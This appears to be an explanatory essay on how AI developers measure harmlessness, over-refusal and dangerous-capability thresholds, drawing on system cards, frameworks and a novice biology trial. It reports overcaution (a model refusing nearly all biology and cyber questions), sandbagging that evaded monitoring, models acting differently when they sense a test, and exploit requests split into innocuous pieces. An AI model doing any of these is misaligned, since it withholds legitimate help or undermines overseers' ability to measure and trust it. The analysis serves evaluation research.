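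### Refusals that withhold needed help

A model that refused every request would get a perfect harmless response rate. Developers therefore also measure over-refusal, or how often a model turns down requests it should answer. Improving one measure can worsen the other. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks (dual-use tasks could serve either defense or attack) more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned down more legitimate ones, as Anthropic acknowledged.

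A model that gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can give safer answers to the former while refusing fewer of the latter. OpenAI says that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both respects.

An over-refusal rate can be close to zero even when some users can hardly get an answer. By Anthropic's count, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of acceptable requests through the API and 0.59% on claude.ai. But according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In Agents' Last Exam, which tests models on long tasks, evaluators found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks.

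The most likely explanation is that Anthropic measured over-refusal without the biology and cybersecurity filters it adds to the model in actual use. Anthropic also drew its requests from its 16 policy areas, whereas the outside testers used professional and scientific tasks. Anthropic's figure reflects the model's own tendency to refuse, but a biologist who needs an answer has to get past the filters too.

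Outside testers then had to decide how to score a refusal. When the filters blocked a question, the system could pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published one score that included them and another that treated every refusal as a failure. All of these scoring methods are defensible.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce mistaken refusals. It continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. People in those fields develop vaccines and treat poisonings, so some of the remaining blocks probably withhold useful help. Anthropic may be right to accept that loss, but a harmless response rate doesn't measure it, because every refusal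 of a dangerous-looking question counts as a success.

Over-refusal rates don't measure the harm caused by refusals well, because they give every refusal the same weight. A student who can't get an explanation of a historical massacre can look it up elsewhere, but a person who is refused an answer about which signs of an overdose call for an ambulance might lose time that matters.

### Partial answers and the person asking

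Many of Fable 5.1's failures fell between a refusal and a full answer. In one test, the user asked for a drug dose to inject. The model declined to name a dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic says that it grades such answers conservatively to find more possible problems, and that many of the answers it flagged discouraged drug use.

Whether advice on injecting a drug more safely is harmful depends on who asked. It could prevent an infection in someone who is going to inject anyway, but it could also make the drug seem manageable to someone who is still hesitating. The grader sees the same words in both cases and usually can't find out which person sent them.

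One approach is to imagine everyone who might send that message and ask which answer would do the most good overall. If 1,000 people ask about safer injection and nearly all of them already use the drug, the advice probably helps. But graders must estimate who the 1,000 people are and how much each would gain or lose, and two careful graders could reach different estimates. For the most severe harms, a grader might reasonably favor refusing all 1,000 to stop one. The criteria "harmless" and "facilitates the requested harm" don't specify when to switch from one approach to the other.

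In some test conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 accepted an academic or protective reason for asking and gave specific details of how abusers groom children. Anthropic argues that literature on protecting children already contains this level of detail, so the answers wouldn't give an abuser meaningful extra help. Similar reasoning would excuse much safer-injection advice, which health services also publish. A critic could accept published material as the baseline and still object that a chatbot makes it easier to find and adapt.

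Graders sometimes have to take a side in a medical disagreement. Fable 5.1 was less likely than its predecessor to suggest substitutes for self-harm, such as holding ice cubes. Anthropic counts this as an improvement because clinicians dispute these methods and research hasn't shown that they meaningfully reduce self-harm. A clinician who recommends these methods could consider the new answers less helpful. The amount of detail is also contentious. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5's answers were longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm.

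In other cases, each answer is harmless on its own and the harm comes from combining them. Testers tried to obtain working exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, by asking Fable 5.1 for generic or educational pieces without revealing the target. Six of ten sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four did only because a weaker AI model supplied the crucial steps. Someone who graded Fable 5.1's answers one at a time could have correctly marked most of them harmless. Anthropic expects that weaker models could get comparable results without Fable 5.1, in which case Fable 5.1 contributed little to the harm.

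### Whether harmlessness tests measure safety

A safety score can rise simply because a model has become more capable. Ren and colleagues investigated this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They took dozens of language models' scores on common tests of knowledge and reasoning and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. This gave them one general capability score per model. They then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with these capability scores.

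"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, including scores on TruthfulQA, which is supposed to measure whether a model avoids repeating popular falsehoods. A developer could therefore train a generally better model and present its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated much less with capability. On the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, more capable models did worse because they knew more hazardous material.

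A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful. If more capable models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. But the score adds little to the capability test results, and it isn't good evidence that the developer's safety work succeeded.

The 2024 study covered models that are now old, but Anthropic's recent figures suggest that refusal scores still don't simply follow capability. Fable 5.1 outperforms Fable 5 on most of Anthropic's capability tests, yet its harmless response rate without a system prompt was 94.67%, lower than Fable 5's 96.94%. Although two models can't establish a general pattern, they show that a developer can't count on the score to rise as capability improves, which makes the score more informative about safety than TruthfulQA was.

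A test is also less informative when nearly every model passes. On claude.ai, the four Claude models for which Anthropic reports single-message results all scored between 98.5% and 99.6%. The test can still detect when a model has become much worse, but it can hardly show which of the four is safest. Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a model never fails. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 of 300 independent tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about the company's alignment tests, stating that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

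Models may also behave better because they recognize a test. In an experiment that Mowshowitz discusses, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals in Claude Opus 4.6 that were associated with noticing an evaluation. The model then cooperated with misuse modestly more often, while most other results changed little. Suppressing the signals could have affected the model in other ways, so the experiment doesn't give a reliable correction to the published scores. But it suggests that the scores slightly overstate how well the model behaves with real users, most of whom don't write like testers.

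## What counts as a dangerous capability

A harmlessness score measures how a model responds when someone asks for harmful help. A capability threshold concerns what the model could do for that person without safeguards, so developers often switch them off to test for it. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the company couldn't rule out that the model without safeguards had reached its "high risk" threshold for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks. Meta judged the remaining risk with safeguards to be "moderate or lower" and released the model.

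A threshold for misuse has to specify who is using the model, what help counts, what the tester compares that help with, and how bad the outcome must be. Developers define these points differently, and some leave one or more undefined.

### Five developers' wordings

The table condenses the wordings of five developers. OpenAI's wordings are from April 2025. The company announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework, but it still applied these wordings to Astra in September.

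| Developer and version | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | *Existing weapons:* significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain them, and deploy them. *New weapons:* lets a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. | No threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | *High:* gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. *Critical:* enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. | *High:* removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. *Critical:* finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems by itself, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. |
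| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
| Meta, 2025 | *Highest tier:* would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, such as people of low or moderate skill making known weapons. | *Highest tier:* would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, such as an automated takeover of a well-protected company network. |
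| xAI, August 2025 | Extra safeguards for requests that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. | The same, for attacks on critical infrastructure. |

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published newer versions of their safety frameworks. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out in April 2026. Meta's second framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

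OpenAI and Anthropic define dangerous capabilities by task, such as creating a known weapon. Google DeepMind's 2025 wording uses an amount of harm instead, which also covers tasks nobody thought to list. But testers then have to work out which tasks would cause that much harm, and two teams could choose different ones.

### Who gets help, and with what

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar pairs of thresholds, one for existing biological and chemical weapons and another for new ones, but they differ in the technical background they specify for existing weapons. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". Anthropic refers to basic technical backgrounds without saying they must be relevant, and gives undergraduate degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example. A civil engineering graduate clearly fits Anthropic's description but may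 not fit OpenAI's. If a model could guide biology graduates through the work but not engineering graduates, testers who recruited biologists would find a dangerous capability and testers who recruited engineers might not.

The thresholds also differ in what the user must be able to do with the model's help. OpenAI's High threshold requires that the novice can create the threat, while Anthropic's requires that the person can create or obtain a weapon and also deploy it. A model that helped someone make a dangerous agent but not spread it would cross OpenAI's threshold, but a reviewer could reasonably conclude that it hadn't crossed Anthropic's. A model that helped someone acquire and release an existing agent would fit Anthropic's wording better than OpenAI's.

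For new weapons, OpenAI's threshold is defined for a user who is an expert, whereas Anthropic's is defined for a well-funded team that lacks a type of specialist of whom there are perhaps only hundreds in the world. Under Anthropic's wording, the model must "functionally substitute" for that specialist. A model that made the best specialists much more productive but couldn't do their job could therefore be Critical at OpenAI and below the threshold at Anthropic. Anthropic's threshold is also hard to test directly, because if there are so few specialists, testers will struggle to recruit enough of them for a trial that compares teams with a specialist to teams with the model.

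Neither company specifies how much help is enough. OpenAI's "counterfactual" means that the person couldn't have got the help otherwise, but OpenAI doesn't quantify "meaningful". Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the EU, narrows this down somewhat with examples. A model in the lowest tier might give step-by-step instructions with specific parameters and troubleshoot "common failure modes". A model in the next tier gives advice similar to a conversation with an expert, which enables "accurate and successful troubleshooting". These examples help to classify extreme cases, but two biologists who read the same transcript of a model correctly diagnosing a fairly common problem could assign the model to different tiers.

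### How bad the outcome has to be

Anthropic's definition covers new weapons whose consequences could be comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. OpenAI uses a similar scale for its Critical threshold and mentions millions of deaths. The two companies' definitions differ more for existing weapons.

Anthropic's threshold covers weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and the policy's examples of catastrophic risk are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". If testers took those examples literally, hardly any existing chemical weapon would qualify. Anthropic evidently reads the threshold more broadly, because it already maintains the protections the policy lists for it. But a future reviewer who wanted to argue that a model fell below the threshold could cite the literal reading.

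OpenAI has two definitions of severe harm for almost the same capabilities. Its Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which follows legal definitions, sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Yet the two documents describe the middle and top tiers for biological and chemical weapons in nearly identical words.

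Suppose a model can help a novice make a poison that could kill 200 people in one building, but nothing worse. The model helps create a "known chemical threat", so it meets the wording of the threshold in both documents. A tester could object that the Preparedness Framework's threshold exists only to prevent severe harm, and that 200 deaths isn't severe harm under that framework. That objection wouldn't work under the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and explains that the Preparedness Framework focuses on the most serious dangers. That is a sensible reason to have two definitions, but the shared wording still has two possible meanings.

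### Cyberattacks and hardened targets

Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical because of its hacking abilities, but an Anthropic model with exactly the same abilities wouldn't cross any of Anthropic's thresholds because of them alone. Anthropic does restrict cyber misuse in its usage policy and tests for it in its system cards. A model's hacking skill could also contribute to the threshold policy's separate threshold for AI systems that might sabotage important work. But the threshold policy's promises about dangerous capabilities don't directly apply to helping human hackers.

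OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers models that automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or automate finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws. Both phrases leave much to the tester's judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary, expresses moderate concern about the company's thresholds, most of all those for cyberattacks. These thresholds matter more than the others because cybersecurity is the only category in which a High rating requires safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

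The Critical threshold describes what a model can do by itself, so testers don't have to measure how much it helps a person or decide what that person would otherwise have used. Its vague wording still mattered when OpenAI assessed Astra. In the expert-led tests that OpenAI described, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. A strict reader could object that two pieces of software aren't "many hardened real-world critical systems", while OpenAI could reply that many important systems run such software. In this case, the company's reading led to more safeguards.

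The threshold also moves over time because it depends on what counts as "hardened". Defenders can use the same AI models to find and fix flaws, so a system that counts as hardened in 2028 may be much harder to break into than one that counted as hardened in 2025. A model with unchanged abilities could then fall below a threshold it once crossed. This makes sense if the aim is to measure danger, since the same abilities are less of a threat when everyone has better defenses. But the result would be misleading if a developer tested against the best-protected systems while most hospitals and water companies still ran old software.

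### The baseline problem

When a threshold depends on how much an AI system helps a person, the baseline could be a world without AI, the AI of a particular year, or whatever is available at the time of the test.

Suppose testers give volunteers a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a weapon. Volunteers with web search succeed 10% of the time, those with existing AI models 15%, and those with the new model 16%.

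| Compared with | Success rate without the new model | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| Existing AI models | 15% | 1 | About 7% |

A developer could truthfully report that the new model raises success by 60%, by six points or by one point. Two reviewers could accept all the same results and still disagree about whether the model provides "significant uplift".

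The size of the gain also depends on how much of the project the test covers. Suppose that making the weapon takes five steps of equal difficulty, and that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. The chance of completing all five is then about 1 in 100,000 with web search (0.10^5), 1 in 13,000 with existing models (0.15^5) and 1 in 9,500 with the new model (0.16^5). The new model makes success more than ten times as likely as web search does, and 38% more likely than existing models do, although its gain over existing models at each step was only 7%. The chance is still far below 1%, but the danger also depends on how many people try and how many would die if one of them succeeded, and a success rate doesn't include either number.

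#### A baseline that rises with the models

Meta's 2025 phrase "uniquely enable" suggests a comparison with everything else available. Google DeepMind's comparison with "widely available" models, which Stelling and colleagues criticized, has a similar effect. Under such a baseline, the danger a developer accepts can rise without anyone loosening the threshold.

Suppose a company considers a five-point gain over available models significant. Each new model, whichever company makes it, raises the volunteers' success rate by one point and becomes the baseline for the next. After 20 releases, the success rate has risen from 15% to 35%, but no company has come close to the five-point threshold. If the companies had used web search as a fixed baseline, the models available at the start would already have reached the threshold.

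The word "uniquely" makes this problem worse. If two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, a strict reader could argue that neither uniquely enables anything, because a criminal who lost access to one could use the other. If one company releases its model a month earlier, that model alone might cross the threshold.

Comparing a model with those already available is still useful for estimating how much risk a single release would add. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one may protect very few people and would also withhold its benefits. Anthropic similarly argues in its policy that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

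Measuring only the risk a model adds is less useful for a threshold meant to trigger stronger safeguards. In the example, 20 companies could each truthfully deny that their own release mattered much, even though together they more than doubled the success rate. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

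The word "available" can be misleading too. A rival's model may have the same ability but refuse to help with weapons, or its developer may restrict it to approved customers. If testers measure the rival's model without its safeguards, they will overestimate what a criminal could get from it and underestimate what the new model adds.

#### A baseline fixed in the past

OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Anthropic's 2023 example for new weapons avoid this upward drift, though they can produce different results. If volunteers in the example had succeeded 12% of the time with the best AI models of 2023, the new model would add six percentage points to the 2021 web-search baseline but only four to the 2023 baseline. Anthropic's threshold still isn't completely fixed, because it refers to expertise that is "currently the primary barrier" to developing new weapons. If AI made that expertise easy to get,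 a reader could argue that it was no longer the main barrier.

A fixed baseline also becomes harder to reproduce each year. To follow OpenAI's wording exactly, testers in 2026 would have to give volunteers the search engines, databases and software of 2021. Testers can block the obvious AI tools, but search engines now show AI-written answers, many web pages contain text from chatbots, and volunteers may remember things a chatbot taught them. If the comparison group gets some of this AI help, the new model will seem to add less than it does.

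As models improve, most leading ones may exceed a threshold set relative to an old baseline. Exceeding it would still indicate that a model needs safeguards, but developers would need additional, higher thresholds to distinguish somewhat dangerous models from much more dangerous ones.

A company can also mix baselines in one document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* places a model in the lowest tier for weapons if it offers "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", with no year given, and in the next tier if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. Suppose today's search engines, with their AI-written answers, would give volunteers a 15% success rate. A new model that raised it to 16% would offer a minimal advantage over those search engines, but it could also offer meaningful help compared with the 10% rate with 2021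 tools. The model would then fit both tiers, and OpenAI would have to choose, because the framework has no rule that the higher tier applies when two fit.

### Two definitions of automated AI research

AI that could do AI research might speed up progress toward every other dangerous capability. Anthropic and OpenAI both include numbers and a baseline for comparison in their thresholds for this capability. These thresholds still leave room for argument, because numbers alone don't make a criterion exact.

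| | Anthropic | OpenAI (Critical) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing researchers | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" |
| Faster progress | Twice the normal rate, observed or expected | A generation of improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Baseline for progress | Both the rate expected without significant AI contributions and the fastest such rate sustained in the past | The pace of 2024 |
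| How long it must last | Not specified | Several months |

A model reaches each company's threshold if it meets either the condition for replacing researchers or the one for faster progress. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, called High, which a model reaches if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

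#### What the numbers mean

To illustrate its doubling, Anthropic supposes that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and improve their methods so that each unit of computing power goes three times as far. Together these produce a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Twice the normal rate means two years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9) rather than the 18-fold that a reader might expect.

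OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3, two of its earlier models, as an example of a generation of improvement, and four weeks as an example of a fifth of the time such a step took in 2024. Five times the 2024 pace is much faster than the doubling in Anthropic's limit. If the 2024 pace was a 9-fold scaleup per year, four months would bring about a 2-fold scaleup at that pace, 4-fold at twice the pace and 39-fold at five times the pace. A company could therefore far exceed Anthropic's limit and still be well below this part of OpenAI's.

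The companies use different baselines, so this comparison is approximate. OpenAI's baseline is a real year, including whatever help its researchers got from AI at the time. Anthropic's is partly an estimate of how fast progress would have been with little help from AI.

#### What the numbers leave open

Both definitions require a way to measure progress. Anthropic refers to "AI aggregate capabilities" and uses effective scaleup as an illustration, but it doesn't name an official measure. OpenAI needs some way to decide which of today's improvements are as large as the one from o1 to o3. A new model might be a full generation ahead on coding tests but only modestly better at scientific writing.

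Even people who agree on how to measure progress could disagree about how fast it would have been without AI. Suppose Anthropic achieved an 81-fold scaleup in one year, and the fastest earlier rate was 9-fold a year. One researcher thinks the company would have managed 9-fold again without AI's help, so the rate has doubled. A second notes that the company bought far more chips than usual and estimates that it would have managed 15-fold without AI. By the second estimate, the observed rate is only about 1.6 times the expected one (log 81 ÷ log 15), and the model hasn't crossed this part of the threshold.

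Nobody can check directly which estimate is right, because that would require a second Anthropic with the same chips and staff but no AI assistance. The company's own experts are probably best placed to make the estimate, since they know its spending and research plans, but they also work for the company that would have to add the protections.

Both companies then have to decide what caused the faster progress. Under Anthropic's fairly cautious wording, it need only be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. OpenAI's threshold requires the model to be "causing" the improvement, without explaining how to separate the model's contribution from that of extra chips or newly hired researchers.

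The condition about replacing staff has gaps too. If Anthropic's researchers cost $400 million a year, models that did all their work for up to $2 billion would meet it. But the policy doesn't specify whether to count the computing power at the price customers pay or at what it costs Anthropic, and those could differ a lot. Which work the models would have to take over is also unclear. Researchers who once wrote code may now spend their days supervising AI systems that write it, so a model that could do everything they did in 2023 might still be unable to do their current jobs.

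Anthropic itself has found this threshold difficult. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In April, it clarified that it meant a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, because readers could have taken its wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress, for example when researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

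Another clarification, in July, covered a harder case, in which a chip shortage would have cut progress from 9-fold to 3-fold a year but AI assistance kept it at 9-fold. Since a 9-fold gain is two successive 3-fold gains, AI has doubled the rate of progress from what it would have been. According to Anthropic, the model still wouldn't cross the threshold, because overall progress hasn't accelerated. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI makes AI progress ever faster, and a steady pace isn't strong evidence of that. A critic could answer that a company in this position already depends heavily on AI to do its research, and that progress could speed up as soon as the chip shortage ended.

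OpenAI calls its measure of faster progress a lagging indicator, meaning it detects the change only after it has happened. By the time a company has sustained five times the 2024 pace for several months, its models may already be several generations more capable. The "superhuman research-scientist agent" criterion is supposed to provide an earlier warning, but it has no numerical threshold. Anthropic can act earlier because an expected doubling is enough, but it would then rely on a forecast that other experts could reasonably dispute.

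## Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

To decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a developer has to use its scores on a set of tasks to infer what people could do with it in the real world. The verdict depends on which tasks represent the danger, how hard the testers try to bring out the model's ability, where they set the cut-off, and how they interpret unclear results.

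### How test scores become a verdict

OpenAI's biology tests of Astra involved all of these choices. For the High threshold, which concerns novices and known threats, OpenAI assumes that a main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, including what people learn at the bench rather than from books, so it asked Astra to work out what had gone wrong in laboratory procedures. For the Critical threshold, which concerns experts and new threats, it tested how well Astra could predict the behavior of proteins and viruses. The scores in brackets count every refusal as a correct answer.

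| Threshold | Subject of the test | Cut-off | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| High | Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| High | Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| High | Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| Critical | Packaging of a virus used to carry genes | 0.600 | 0.528 |
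| Critical | Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Critical | Cell entry by bat coronaviruses | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Critical | Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra beat the cut-off on three of the four High tests, if refusals count as correct, and on none of the Critical tests. OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High but didn't need to treat it as Critical.

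One of those results depended on how refusals were scored. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly and refused 16 others. A refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. OpenAI counted all 16 as correct, which gave a score of 90%. SecureBio, which ran its own tests of Astra, leaves refused questions out. That method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Counting refusals as wrong would give 63%, well below the cut-off.

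OpenAI is considering retiring that test and the one on unpublished procedures, because models may be nearing the highest scores the tests can usefully measure. That would leave two High tests, one with a score above its cut-off and one with a score below.

The cut-offs are debatable too. For three of the High tests, OpenAI set the cut-off at roughly the score that the top fifth of human experts reach. A model above that level can troubleshoot better on paper than most specialists, but a novice might not understand its advice or notice when it is wrong. OpenAI says it found it difficult to set cut-offs for three of the Critical tests, and drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. If the cut-off on the packaging test had been 0.5 instead of 0.6, Astra would have exceeded it.

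A low score is strong evidence against danger only if the user would need the tested skill from the model. OpenAI's four Critical tests all concern biological design, but OpenAI also lists generating ideas, practical laboratory work and laboratory automation as obstacles to making a new threat. An expert already good at design might want the model's help with one of those. OpenAI says it is working to cover more of these areas.

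A model can also score low because testers failed to draw out its full ability. For the Critical tests, OpenAI therefore also tried a version of Astra trained to help with requests that the ordinary model refuses. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, is a harder problem. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This makes any low score slightly less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Astra hid anything in the biology tests. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe".

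Developers know little about how much evaluation awareness matters in practice. Using interpretability tools, Anthropic found signs in 43% of its automated behavior audits that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behavior. The audits examined conduct rather than dangerous skills, so the 43% figure can't be used to correct a capability score.

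### Two burdens of proof

Suppose two reviewers look at the same test results and agree there is a 30% chance that a model is above a threshold. The first assumes a model is dangerous until the developer shows otherwise, and wants safeguards unless the chance is below 5%. The second assumes a model is safe until someone shows it is dangerous, and wants safeguards only if the chance is above 95%. They will reach opposite verdicts even though they agree on the facts, as they would for any chance between 5% and 95%.

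The better burden of proof depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the chance that the model is above the threshold, *L* the loss if a dangerous model goes without safeguards, and *C* the cost of safeguards on a model that didn't need them. Leaving the safeguards out has an expected loss of *pL*, and adding them has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. If the safeguards work, they are therefore worth adding whenever *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

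If missing a danger would do 99 times as much harm as an unnecessary safeguard, the developer should act once the chance of danger exceeds 1%. This favors the first reviewer when the possible harm is a catastrophe and the safeguard is a filter that inconveniences some biologists. The argument weakens as the safeguard becomes more burdensome. If the safeguard meant stopping development altogether, *C*, the harm from applying it unnecessarily, would be much larger, and the chance of danger needed to justify it would be much higher.

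In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability for cyberattacks. It said that extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined this capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the model "did not demonstrate" such autonomy on proxy tests and internal experts had confirmed this. The company also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. A watchdog group disputed OpenAI's reading of its own safety framework and accused the company of breaking California's AI safety law.

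The first reviewer's burden of proof would have required OpenAI to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which is hard to do with proxies alone. The lack of a definitive test would therefore have counted against the company. Six months later, OpenAI took precautions with Astra because it could not rule out a dangerous level of ability.

A finding that a model "did not demonstrate" a capability can still be good evidence that the model lacks it, if skilled testers tried hard to elicit it and the model kept failing. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried, which readers can't tell from the phrase alone.

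### ASL-3 and the "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic took on the first reviewer's burden of proof in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The company's policy at the time tied each level to a set of safeguards. The ASL-3 rules for released models were mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from getting chemical or biological weapons. To comply, Anthropic built classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers.

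Anthropic hadn't established that the model was above the threshold. In February 2026, it wrote that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but that it had substantial doubt about whether they had passed them. It said it had applied the safeguards as a precaution. It had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

Its main example was biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

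A precautionary verdict was enough to get the safeguards built. Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed an important threshold, the evidence would help persuade other developers and governments to act, but "we can't rule it out" was too weak a case to do that. A government asked to restrict a whole industry will usually want someone to show the danger first.

A developer can more easily treat doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold as a reason for safeguards when it has the resources to put them in place. Anthropic says it could implement ASL-3 on its own, but that the safeguards it had imagined for higher levels might be impossible without help from other companies or governments.

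Testing people instead of models could resolve the ambiguity. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial but found the results ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A trial published that same month had both of these problems. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools, while the other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

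The participants worked in a real laboratory in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had safety training but no instruction in the work itself. The five tasks resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

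In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Because so few people completed all three, the researchers later built a statistical model that pooled results from all five tasks.

| Comparison | Success with AI ÷ success without AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three core tasks, from the pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
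| A typical task of this kind, from the pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that AI made no difference to novices' success rate, and a ratio of 2 would mean that AI doubled it. All three intervals contain both numbers, so the trial's results are consistent with either possibility.

The trial had too few successes to support a finding of "no uplift". The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. As a result, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the observed ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

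There were also signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 69% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. In the pooled model, the chance that AI helps with a typical task is about 86%.

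The results don't establish "dangerous uplift" either. The difference in cell culture fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059), although it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The models often gave wrong answers about DNA assembly, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Even if the true ratio for the core tasks were 2.62, the top of the observed interval, the share of novices finishing them would rise only from 6.6% to about 17%.

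The two burdens of proof lead to opposite readings of this trial. Suppose a developer defined significant uplift as a doubling of the success rate. A reviewer who wants proof of danger would conclude that the models are below the threshold because the intervals include 1, while a reviewer who wants danger ruled out would ask for safeguards because the intervals also include 2. If the developer had chosen a tripling, both could agree that these models fell short, at least for novices like these. But developers haven't chosen a number, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much uplift is meaningful.

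The trial also leaves the question open for today's models. Participants used models available in mid-2025, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to analyze, so more skilled users might have got more help from the same models. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to complete the whole project. They warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

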